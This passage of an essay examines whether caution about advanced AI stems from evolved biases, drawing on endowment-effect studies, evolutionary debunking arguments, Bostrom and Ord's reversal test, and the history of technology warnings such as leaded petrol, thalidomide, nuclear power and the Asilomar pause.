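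Baratgin and colleagues think manners also explain the Hadza results, and the way the items were given out supports this. According to Apicella and colleagues' *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013), the researcher gave out the biscuits and lighters on her last day in camp, when she normally gave presents, and in one version of the test told people, "This is a gift for you." In the other version, she tossed a coin to decide which item a person would own, and nobody held the item before choosing. That should have made a swap feel less rude, but the Hadza near the village traded slightly less often in this version, about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent in the gift version. Manners can't explain the capuchins' reluctance to trade either, though people and monkeys may refuse for different reasons.

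### How strong is loss aversion?

In the best-known experiments, people who owned a mug wanted about twice as much money for it as others would pay. Economists often take this to mean that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. This bias can keep someone in whichever of two equally good jobs she starts with. Suppose one job pays better, the other is more pleasant, and she values the two advantages equally. Switching in either direction would then mean a loss that feels about twice as large as the gain.

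Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, doubt that owners value their things more. In a meta-analysis and three experiments, they found that owning an item didn't change people's opinion of its quality or of what it should sell for. Sellers may ask a high price because they want a good deal, just as buyers do when they offer a low one. If so, the two-to-one ratio exaggerates loss aversion. Others, including Kellen Mrkva, Eric Johnson and colleagues, have replied that loss aversion is real but varies with circumstances. It also seems to affect choices that don't involve ownership. Bostrom and Ord describe a study in which both doctors and patients changed their preference between surgery and radiation for lung cancer when researchers presented the same results as deaths instead of survivals.

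The strength of the endowment effect also varies between cultures. Apicella and colleagues cite research in which students of East Asian descent showed a weaker effect than Western students, and in which encouraging people to think of themselves as part of a group weakened it. Finding loss aversion in every country would not prove that people inherit it, because people in every country now grow up with money, shops and private property. This is why researchers sought out the isolated Hadza.

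If people do inherit a tendency to count losses double, they would reject many good changes, but only those whose gains are less than twice their losses. A voter who thinks the possible losses from AI are ten times the gains would still oppose it after correcting for this bias, because the losses would still be five times the gains. A critic would have to show that she overestimates the losses by much more than loss aversion can explain.

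### Conservatives and frightening pictures

A separate line of research seemed to connect resistance to change with the body's response to danger. In 2008 Douglas Oxley and colleagues showed 46 people in Nebraska frightening pictures, such as a spider on someone's face, and measured how much they sweated. Conservatives appeared to react more strongly than liberals. The result encouraged researchers to look for the biological roots of political opinion, and journalists were still reporting it a decade later.

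The claim that conservatives have stronger physiological responses to threats inspired Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues, among others, but they could not replicate the finding. They published their plan in advance, tested 202 people in Philadelphia in 2018, and found no connection between conservatism and the strength of the response (University of Amsterdam, *Replication study contradicts claim that conservatives have stronger physiological responses to threats*, 2020). They also ran looser versions of the test with 352 people in the United States and 81 in the Netherlands. In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (2020), they report that none of these tests supported the original claim and that they found no effect of disgust either.

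The question isn't fully settled. Live Science's *Conservatives aren't more fearful than liberals, study finds* describes later work in which the link between conservatism and sensitivity to threats depended on which threat researchers asked about. The work also didn't establish whether fear makes people conservative or conservatives learn what to fear from their party.

### The appetite for new things

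People who dislike new technology still buy a lot of it. In many rich countries, most adults owned a smartphone within about ten years of the first iPhone, and hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Fisher remarks that social media seems to grow more popular however sceptical people are about it. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare when humans use technology*, argue that new technologies create problems that people try to solve with more technology, in a "never-ending cycle" that usually leaves people worse suited to their surroundings. On their account, the behaviour that no longer serves us is adopting new technology too readily, not avoiding it.

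If people had a deep aversion to new devices, we would expect companies to have much more trouble selling them. Buying something is weak evidence of trusting it, though. A parent who thinks phones are bad for children may still buy one for her daughter, because the daughter's friends arrange everything by phone. A programmer may use a chatbot every day and still want companies to stop building stronger ones.

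Status quo bias and the endowment effect may even help AI companies, because both favour whatever people already have, and for a growing number of people that includes AI. In the mug experiments, the students were reluctant to give up something they had owned for only a few minutes, even though the mug and the chocolate were equally new to them. Xiao and colleagues note that sellers use this reluctance when they offer free trials, because customers find it hard to send back a product they have at home. People who have had an AI assistant for a year may be similarly reluctant to give it up.

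### What better evidence would look like

To support the claim that people have an evolved aversion to new technology, researchers would first need to measure the aversion while controlling for what people know. They could offer people two tools that are equally useful, safe and easy to return, and say that one is new. Smiley and Fisher's first experiment comes closest, but it found a small effect that did not clearly replicate. Their participants also never had to use aerogel.

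If an aversion to new technology evolved, it would have to appear in people with very different upbringings. A good test would be to offer isolated Hadza an unfamiliar tool alongside one they know. Apicella and colleagues offered them lighters, a newer technology than the fire drill. The Hadza value lighters highly, and even the men, who know how to use the drill, prefer a lighter or a match. This one preference doesn't settle the matter, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people inherited an aversion to new technology.

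Researchers would also need evidence of inheritance. They could test whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how wary they are of new technology, or whether very young children avoid new tools before they can have learned to. They would still have to explain why avoiding new tools helped our ancestors, who rarely met any for most of prehistory. People made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years. Those who did meet a better tool would usually have gained by copying it. If Henrich is right that people survived by imitating their more successful neighbours, selection may have favoured a readiness to adopt new tools as much as a suspicion of them.

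There is better reason to think that people inherit more general tendencies, such as a wariness of unfamiliar food or the habit of treating a doubtful noise as a danger, which error management explains. Hanson or Shermer could say that caution about AI grows out of one of these, without any special aversion to technology. People's reluctance to swap a biscuit does not test that claim, which requires evidence that people with more of the tendency worry more about AI than others who hold the same views about what AI can do and how likely it is to go wrong.

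## Whether an evolved origin discredits a judgement

Suppose researchers found that people who are easily startled by noises worry more about AI than others who know the same facts. That would be fair evidence that an inherited tendency causes some of the worry, but critics of caution would still need to explain why this makes the worry unreasonable. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an attempt to discredit a belief by pointing to its cause.

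### From a cause to a criticism

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of these arguments. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

1. People are cautious about advanced AI because of an evolved disposition (the causal premise).
2. That disposition does not track how dangerous advanced AI really is (the tracking premise).
3. Therefore, their caution is unjustified.

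The causal premise can't support the conclusion without the tracking premise. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who suffered from an agonising skin disease. Some people have suggested that the disease made him loathe himself and so led him to his theory of alienation. Even if it did, anyone who wants to reject the theory has to find something wrong with Marx's reasons. True beliefs have causes too, so rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy.

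But some causes do discredit a belief. If a man tosses a coin to decide whether his train leaves at nine, he has no good reason to believe the answer, because the coin would have landed the same way whenever the train left. Kahane calls such a process "off track". He thinks most off-track influences are less random than a coin toss. For example, a doting mother admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much.

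We can put the tracking premise in terms of probabilities. Suppose people would be 90 per cent likely to worry about AI if it were dangerous, and also 90 per cent likely to worry if it were harmless. We then learn nothing from their worry, and someone who put the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent on other evidence should keep that estimate. If people would be only 60 per cent likely to worry about harmless AI, their worry is weak evidence of danger, and she should raise her estimate to about 14 per cent. She shouldn't lower it in either case. Kahane similarly says that a debunking argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false.

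The causal premise also has to be stronger than it first appears. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't cast doubt on relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause exclude causes that do track the truth. A woman might first feel uneasy about AI because of an inherited tendency, then read the research and find good arguments for her view. Her belief would then rest on those arguments. A critic could reply that her unease also determined which arguments she found convincing, and sometimes that will be true. One test is whether she would have become less worried if the research had been reassuring.

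Debunking arguments are strongest when a judgement rests only on intuition. A voter who can say only that AI feels wrong is more vulnerable to them than Scott Alexander, who gave an argument that others can check.

Kahane points out that a debunker need not know which evolutionary explanation of a disposition is correct, as long as some process that doesn't track the truth probably produced it. A disposition that arose by chance rather than selection is even less likely to track the truth. So it may not matter much to critics of caution whether it comes from loss aversion or from a fear of strangers. But they still have to show that people inherit a strong tendency towards caution, and there is little evidence that they do.

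### Facts and values

Most evolutionary debunking arguments are about values, and they don't transfer easily to beliefs about danger. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever values helped them reproduce. If there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, selection could have led us to them only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck.

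Street doesn't say that an evolved origin discredits judgements about fires and predators. A creature that failed to notice a predator might be eaten, so selection favoured creatures that noticed. She contrasts predators with the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, which most organisms can't detect because a sense for them would use energy without helping the organism survive.

Whether an AI system will escape human control is a question of fact, like whether a predator is near. But none of our ancestors met an AI system, so natural selection can't have given us a sense for dangerous ones. At most we have inherited responses to things that AI may resemble, such as powerful strangers. Those responses will be a good guide only if AI is like a powerful stranger in the ways that matter.

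Caution also involves the value judgement that extinction would be bad. A critic might argue that this judgement's evolved origin discredits it, and Street does count the belief that survival is worth having among the judgements that selection explains. She also counts the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which many people now reject. Hanson could use this second example to support his complaint about "othering" AIs.

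The same argument would debunk far more than the critic wants. Kahane notes that evolution explains our concern for ourselves, our altruism, and our attitudes to pleasure and pain about as well as it explains anything else we value. Someone who dismisses the wish for humanity to survive as a product of evolution should also dismiss the wish for cures and longer lives, which would leave little reason to want advanced AI. Kahane adds that these arguments work only if there are moral truths independent of our attitudes. Street concludes that there are none, and that what is valuable depends on what we value. On her view, people who want humanity to survive don't have to show that their wish matches an independent moral truth.

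### The right action for the wrong reason

By the logic of error management, even a small chance of disaster can be worth acting on, so an inherited disposition can exaggerate a danger and still lead people to the right action. Suppose a voter would want AI development to slow down if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 per cent. Anxiety leads her to estimate it at 30 per cent, when the evidence supports only 3 per cent. Correcting this tenfold error wouldn't change her vote, because 3 per cent is still above her threshold. The correction would change her vote if the evidence put the chance below 1 per cent, at 0.3 per cent for example.

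A critic of public caution therefore has to show that an estimate of the risk from AI, once corrected for evolved bias, would be too low to justify caution. A debunking argument can't provide that estimate, so the critic needs evidence about AI.

### Reasons to suspect complacency

Mismatch can also make people too calm. Many people think it wrong to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Kahane discusses an explanation from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who suggests that people have killed each other at close quarters for so long that we inherited a horror of it, whereas killing through machinery is too recent to arouse the same response. Kahane warns that explanations like this are far from proved. But if Greene is right, people may feel little alarm even at severe harm that software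 does through a long chain of computers.

People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) introduces it in a chapter on biases in judging global risks by asking whether an English word is more likely to have R as its first letter or its third. R is more common as the third letter, but most people choose the first because words like "rope" come to mind faster than words like "park". Similarly, people who have lived through a flood may overestimate the chance of another, and people may underestimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened because they have no example to remember.

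The lawyer Jonathan Wiener thinks this leads societies to neglect the very worst risks. Wiener (2016) calls this neglect the tragedy of the uncommons, in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can watch a fishery decline and learn to cooperate, but they can't learn this way from a disaster that is extremely rare or that leaves nobody to learn from it.

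He gives three causes. People overlook dangers they have no examples of, and they become numb when the number of victims is very large. The law also deters too weakly, because a company that would go bankrupt paying for a small disaster has nothing more to lose from an enormous one, and nobody could sue if a disaster destroyed the courts.

Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. An airline may be unsure whether a new aircraft is safe, but investigators can study the first crash and prevent the next. He does not think every precaution against catastrophe is wise, because a badly chosen one might make a different catastrophe more likely.

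He also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual complaint that the public panics while experts stay calm. AI fits his account only partly, because most people already say it is developing too fast, and films have given them plenty of fictional examples of murderous machines. But people may worry about AI and still worry too little about extinction, especially if they think first of lost jobs or faked videos.

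People can be insensitive to large differences in the number of victims. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people respond to human deaths in the same way, they may be little more alarmed by the death of everyone than by the death of a million people.

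The neglect of probability that Sunstein describes can instead make people too fearful. They may pay almost as much to remove a tiny chance of a dreadful outcome as to remove a chance twenty times larger. So people might be more alarmed by a frightening enough story about AI than the odds justify, and hardly alarmed at all by a danger that nobody has described vividly.

The people building AI have biases too. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners tend to underestimate the costs, delays and risks of their projects and overestimate the benefits. Developers may also stand to make a lot of money. Kahane counts self-interest among the off-track influences on belief, and an executive whose shares will make her rich if her company keeps building has a motive to think its systems are safe, whether or not they are. Anyone who dismisses a voter's worry because it has an evolved origin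 should also dismiss the executive's confidence because of her financial motive.

A researcher whose salary depends on AI being dangerous has a motive to believe that it is. An executive might be right about her systems, because she knows more about them than almost anyone. Kahane says there may be debunking explanations for both sides of a dispute. When there are, both sides should pay more attention to evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's temperament or income. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that attempts to work out which way our biases point on balance are speculative at best, because we have so many and they favour different conclusions.

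### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord faced a similar stalemate over whether to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering. Supporters suspected opponents of being biased against novelty, but could be accused of the opposite bias themselves. Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to decide between the two sides.

If someone thinks that changing a quantity in either direction would have bad consequences overall, she has to explain why no change to it could improve matters. If she can't, we have "reason to suspect" status quo bias. Most people who oppose raising human intelligence would also oppose lowering it, so they have to explain why the present level happens to be the best one available.

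The test is based on reasoning about local optima. A local optimum is a value from which a small move in either direction makes things worse, like the top of a hill. A walker lost in fog could be almost anywhere, and few places are hilltops, so if she insists that every direction leads downhill, we should ask how she knows.

Bostrom and Ord give a real example from a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and even wondered whether longevity had already increased too far. It said it wouldn't want shorter lives either, but denied that the present lifespan was ideal, and moved on. Bostrom and Ord think that if the council believed both changes would be bad, it should have argued for that view.

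There is often a good reason to keep things as they are. Making everybody four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, cars and doorways suit people of the present height. Bostrom and Ord accept that we might sensibly leave height alone.

### Four ways to answer it

Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of answer. One is that evolution has already found the best value. This is plausible for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because selection would have removed hearts that were too large or too small. But it works only if the trait has the same role and trade-offs today as it had for our ancestors, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped people to reproduce also makes their lives go well. Intelligence does not meet these conditions. A larger brain needs more food, which was once a serious disadvantage and is now a trivial one in rich countries.

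Another answer is that the change would be too disruptive, even if the result would be better. Schools would have to rewrite their lessons for cleverer children, for instance. Bostrom and Ord reply that people would go through this disruption once and enjoy the benefits permanently.

People can also argue that if a change might bring small gains or enormous losses, it may be prudent to keep things as they are, even if we are probably not at a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone doesn't justify this, because results can also be much better than anyone expects, so the expected losses have to exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could hardly have foreseen medicine, music or poetry. Greater intelligence might also help people prevent other disasters,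 such as pandemics, so a cautious person has to count the risks it would remove as well as those it would add.

The remaining answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no general reason to create new people just because their lives would be good. Someone who holds this view may see no reason to replace us with cleverer descendants. But Bostrom and Ord point out that hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become less intelligent. If becoming slightly less intelligent would be bad for an existing person, we need an explanation of why becoming slightly more intelligent wouldn't be good for her.

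### The double reversal test

To deal with these answers together, Bostrom and Ord designed a more elaborate test. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were before the contamination unless somebody intervenes, perhaps by adding more of the chemical. Almost nobody would favour that. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why it would be bad to raise it to the same level when the water was never contaminated.

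The double reversal test applies to someone who thinks that either raising or lowering a quantity would be bad overall. We ask her to imagine that a natural cause threatens to change the quantity. We then ask whether people should act to keep it where it is. If she says yes, we ask whether they should undo their action when the natural cause is about to vanish. If she says no to this second question, there is a strong initial case that the action would have been good even without the threat.

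The test separates two meanings of "the status quo", which can be the present level of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Someone who defends the present level before the poisoning, but chooses to leave things alone afterwards, has switched meanings. Her answer to the final question should already account for disruption, risk and similar concerns, so she can't easily appeal to them again.

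### Clarke's criticism

Clarke thinks Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it creates. He also argues that they overlooked one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed. The double reversal test has had little influence. Ten years after it was published, Clarke could find no philosopher who had applied it in print.

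He is unconvinced by the story of the *Australopithecus* tribe. More intelligent members of the tribe would probably have found ways to live longer, which he counts as a clear benefit. But people in traditional societies who live simple lives seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones, so he sees no good reason to think the tribe would have become happier.

Clarke also separates two fears that opponents of enhancement tend to treat as one. An attempt to raise intelligence might succeed but have bad side effects, or it might go wrong and harm the people it was meant to help. People who worry about AI could make the same distinction. An AI system may do exactly what its owner wants and put a million people out of work, or it may ignore what anybody wants. Solving the problem of control would not help the people who lost their jobs.

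### Is there a status quo bias about AI?

Neither Bostrom and Ord's article nor Clarke's is about AI, but we can apply the reversal test to a quantity such as the pace of AI development. People who say that AI is developing too fast think a slower pace would be better, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias about the pace. The same is true of people who want faster development. Anyone who thinks that both a slower and a faster pace would be worse than today's has the burden of explaining why.

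It would be a surprising coincidence if today's pace of AI development were the best one for society, because nobody chose it for that reason. It results from competition between companies, the supply of chips and the amount that investors are willing to spend. A defender of the current pace might argue that American companies would lose their lead to China if they slowed down, and would have no time to test their systems if they sped up. Bostrom and Ord ask for this kind of explanation, but the defender would also need evidence that the market happened to strike the right balance between these risks.

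A critic may object that pace is the wrong quantity to consider, because people who want a slower pace are really trying to keep the world as it is. We can then apply the test to the level of capability instead, and ask someone who doesn't want AI to become more capable whether it would be better if the best systems were only as capable as they were in 2021. She may say yes, in which case she isn't defending the present level either. If she says no, she has to explain why today's level is better than both a higher and a lower one.

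Someone who wants to keep AI at today's level of capability can't appeal to evolution, because no selection process has adapted AI to human welfare over thousands of generations. The disruption caused by change is a more promising argument. Bostrom and Ord could dismiss it for human intelligence because people would have to adjust only once. If AI improves every few months, a school that has just rewritten its lessons may have to rewrite them again before it benefits. But this objection is only to the pace of improvement, so it doesn't justify keeping AI at today's level for ever.

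Her best answer is to appeal to risk. She can argue that people have some experience of today's systems and have so far coped with them, so returning to weaker ones would give up useful tools without making anyone much safer, while moving to far more capable systems might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and point out that AI might help to prevent pandemics. She can also appeal to option value, which they do not discuss and which can justify waiting even if the expected gains are larger.

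Person-affecting ethics also supports caution about AI more than it supports opposition to enhancement. If AI replaced humanity with happier machines, this view would give us no reason to welcome the exchange, and the people who died would have lost a great deal. But people with fatal illnesses already exist, and a delay could deprive them of a cure. A cautious person could also follow Nebel and defend particular existing things because they are valuable, but she would have to name them.

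The double reversal test is less awkward for someone who worries about advanced AI than for opponents of enhancement. Suppose an earthquake destroys half the world's advanced chips, and programmers write more efficient software that keeps AI as capable as before. Once factories reopen and replace the lost chips, the new software would make AI much more capable than it is today. Perhaps governments shouldn't then limit how many chips companies may use to train new systems, but the proposal is hardly absurd. Poisoning the water would injure everyone who drank it, whereas limiting chips would mainly mean giving up some benefits. She can therefore support the limit and remain consistent.

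Bostrom and Ord also warn, in a footnote, that the reversal test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Suppose a patient takes 10 milligrams of a drug each day. If she refuses both 9 and 11 milligrams, her doctor may wonder how she can be so sure that 10 is exactly right. If she refuses both 0 and 100, he has no reason to suspect a bias, because the best dose could easily lie in between.

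A slightly better coding assistant is like raising a drug dose from ten milligrams to eleven, and a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work may be more like raising it to a hundred. Someone can welcome the first and oppose the second without contradiction. But companies may get from one to the other through small improvements, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before. A doctor who raises a dose one milligram at a time checks the patient before each increase and has to wait long enough between increases for side effects to appear.

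## How earlier warnings about technology turned out

Some past warnings about new technology were right, and the record is harder to interpret than either side of the debate about AI tends to admit. People who think the public is too cautious about AI often point out that earlier generations feared electricity, bicycles and the radio. If people had always feared new technology and always been wrong, their fear of AI would tell us very little about AI.

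### Fears that now look silly

The Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter, collects reports about now-familiar things from when they were new. Its newsletter has covered campaigns against the Walkman and the beeper, and a hundred years of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs. The AI researcher Andrew Ng praised the archive for documenting the alarm over electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, and wondered whether statements about AI and human extinction would one day appear there too. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) called the worry about AI that produces text and images another "tech panic", and advised lawmakers to hold off on new rules for the technology until the hysteria had passed.

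The Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma spent 16 years on a more careful history, *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), which covers almost six centuries of disputes. Harvard's announcement of the book, *Why important innovations stall* (2016), gives several examples. Italians in the seventeenth century called coffee "Satan's Drink", and people in England, France and Germany said it caused sterility. Americans called margarine "Bull Butter" and blamed it for baldness and stunted growth. Swedes called the early telephone the "Devil's Instrument".

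Juma thinks some of these reactions, such as disgust at new foods, have evolutionary roots, but he gives at least as much attention to people's interests. Dairy farmers, for example, had an obvious motive to disparage margarine. In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), Juma describes how Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have undermined religious leaders. The rulers relented when print seemed to strengthen their own power. Juma also finds that people resist a technology more when they expect a few people to benefit and many to bear the risks.

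Some doubters were right at the time. Early tractors were hardly better than horses. The mobile phone Motorola introduced in 1983 cost $4,000 and took ten hours to charge for half an hour of talk, so people had good reason to dismiss it even if they had no fear of new technology.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben examines worries about children and the media. She begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Later experts raised nearly identical fears about comic books, television, video games and social media.

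Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no good theory from studying the previous technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether radio makes children anxious. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the public worries about that instead.

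In Orben's account, these worries disappeared because people moved on. Their disappearance is often taken as proof that they were baseless, but evidence didn't calm the public in any of her cases. Some predictions came true and people stopped minding. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* gives the example of moralists who feared that cars would encourage dating and casual sex. Cars did encourage both, and most people came to accept it.

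How people choose these cases also matters. The Pessimists Archive says that it wants to cure fear of the new, and that its supporters fund it to encourage and defend technological progress. Someone who collects foolish warnings will find plenty, but won't learn what share of all warnings were foolish.

### Warnings that came true

Some early warnings about technology were right, including those about leaded petrol. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when American companies wanted to add it to petrol in the 1920s. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), many experts warned of the danger at a one-day hearing in 1925. An alcohol additive would have worked just as well, and experts thought it cleaner, but the companies chose lead. For several decades, almost all the research on its safety came from industry. By the mid-1970s,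 cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. After governments phased out leaded petrol, the amount of lead in children's blood fell quickly.

The response to asbestos took even longer. An earlier volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. Governments acted much faster on CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production.

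One cautious official kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors in West Germany and many other countries prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company kept pressing her to approve the drug. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew it because it was causing severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. An official count found 17 in the United States, where the American company had given doctors samples.

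Kelsey had not predicted that thalidomide would cause birth defects. Her first specific worry was that it might damage patients' nerves. But she didn't need to know what was wrong with the drug to see that the company hadn't shown it to be safe, and while she waited, other countries discovered the birth defects. Americans lost little by the delay because thalidomide was only a sedative and they had others. They would have lost far more if she had delayed a cure for a fatal disease.

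### Counting the false alarms

Anyone can pick cases that suit their argument, so a systematic count would be better. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out how often governments had acted against dangers that didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner described this work again for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

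Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk didn't exist. They judged the evidence from reviews by international bodies where possible, then from national agencies, and otherwise from scientific journals.

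| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government had acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms were about disease rather than new technology. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return in force, and it didn't. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base killed one soldier, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. In this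 case, caution about the disease led officials to hurry. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the head of the programme thought it would then take too long to distribute.

The other two cases do involve products that people feared. The government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a process that doesn't occur in humans. The government was also slow to let companies irradiate food to kill bacteria, even though this is safe for consumers.

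Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed alarms, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They began with alleged false alarms, so they can show how many of those allegations were sound, but not how many of all alarms were false. Similarly, if investigators examined 88 prisoners who said they were innocent and cleared four, we would not know how often courts convict the innocent, and we would know even less about how many guilty people go free.

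The study's verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study often classified a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, it treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real, and it treated statistical associations as causes.

The 32 unsettled cases are almost as important, because some have since become clearer. *New study adds to evidence that mobile phones are not associated with cancer* (2025), from the Australian radiation safety agency ARPANSA, reports that two reviews commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and a range of cancers. If half of the 32 turned out to be false alarms, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

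The requirement that a government had acted makes sense in a study of regulation, but it excludes some public fears that did harm. No government withdrew the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, over the claim that it caused autism, so that scare doesn't count. But the claim was false, and it led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. A study of whether the public's fears are reliable should include it.

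The study does show that people who compile lists of false alarms make many mistakes. Their lists wrongly included acid rain, ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the strongest case of caution that led to deaths. Robin Hanson thinks voters blocked it. Burning coal releases fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what a quarter of a million homes use in a year. Their estimate for nuclear power was below 0.1 deaths per terawatt-hour.

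Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed far fewer people, though nobody knows exactly how many. Irish Environment contrasts the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate of 4,000 deaths with the European Environment Agency's range of 17,000 to 68,000 cancer deaths over 50 years, the top of which is less than 4 per cent of 1.8 million.

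These figures are for the plants that countries built. To measure the harm caution did, we need to know what would have happened without it. Germany is a fairly good test case, because its government decided to close its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures had caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because Germany burned more coal than it otherwise would have. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million people worldwide might have lived longer if countries had kept expanding nuclear power as fast as they were before the mid-1970s, but this assumes that the early growth could have continued for decades.

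Hansen and Tickner doubt that fear stopped nuclear power in the United States. By September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, electricity companies had already delayed 57 of their 191 nuclear projects by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Their doubt is reasonable, but fear may also have made reactors more expensive by encouraging stricter rules.

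Hansen and Tickner are less convincing when they say that defenders of nuclear power define risk too narrowly by ignoring radioactive waste and the price of electricity. They give no estimate of the deaths from coal and gas, which is a much larger omission.

People who opposed nuclear power were right that reactors could have terrible accidents. But they mistakenly compared nuclear power with perfect safety, when the alternative was often coal. Coal killed people every day, but those deaths didn't make the news and people were used to them.

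### A pause that ended

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria, a species that lives in the human gut, might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

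About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and agreed to end the pause for most experiments and match the precautions to the danger. Researchers could do the safest work in an ordinary laboratory. For riskier work they needed sealed rooms, and bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

The pause had lasted about seven months. The American government turned the agreement into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the work was safe. In one test, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that mice exposed to the bacteria did not become infected. By 1978 scientists had used modified bacteria to make human insulin, and diabetics could buy it in 1982.

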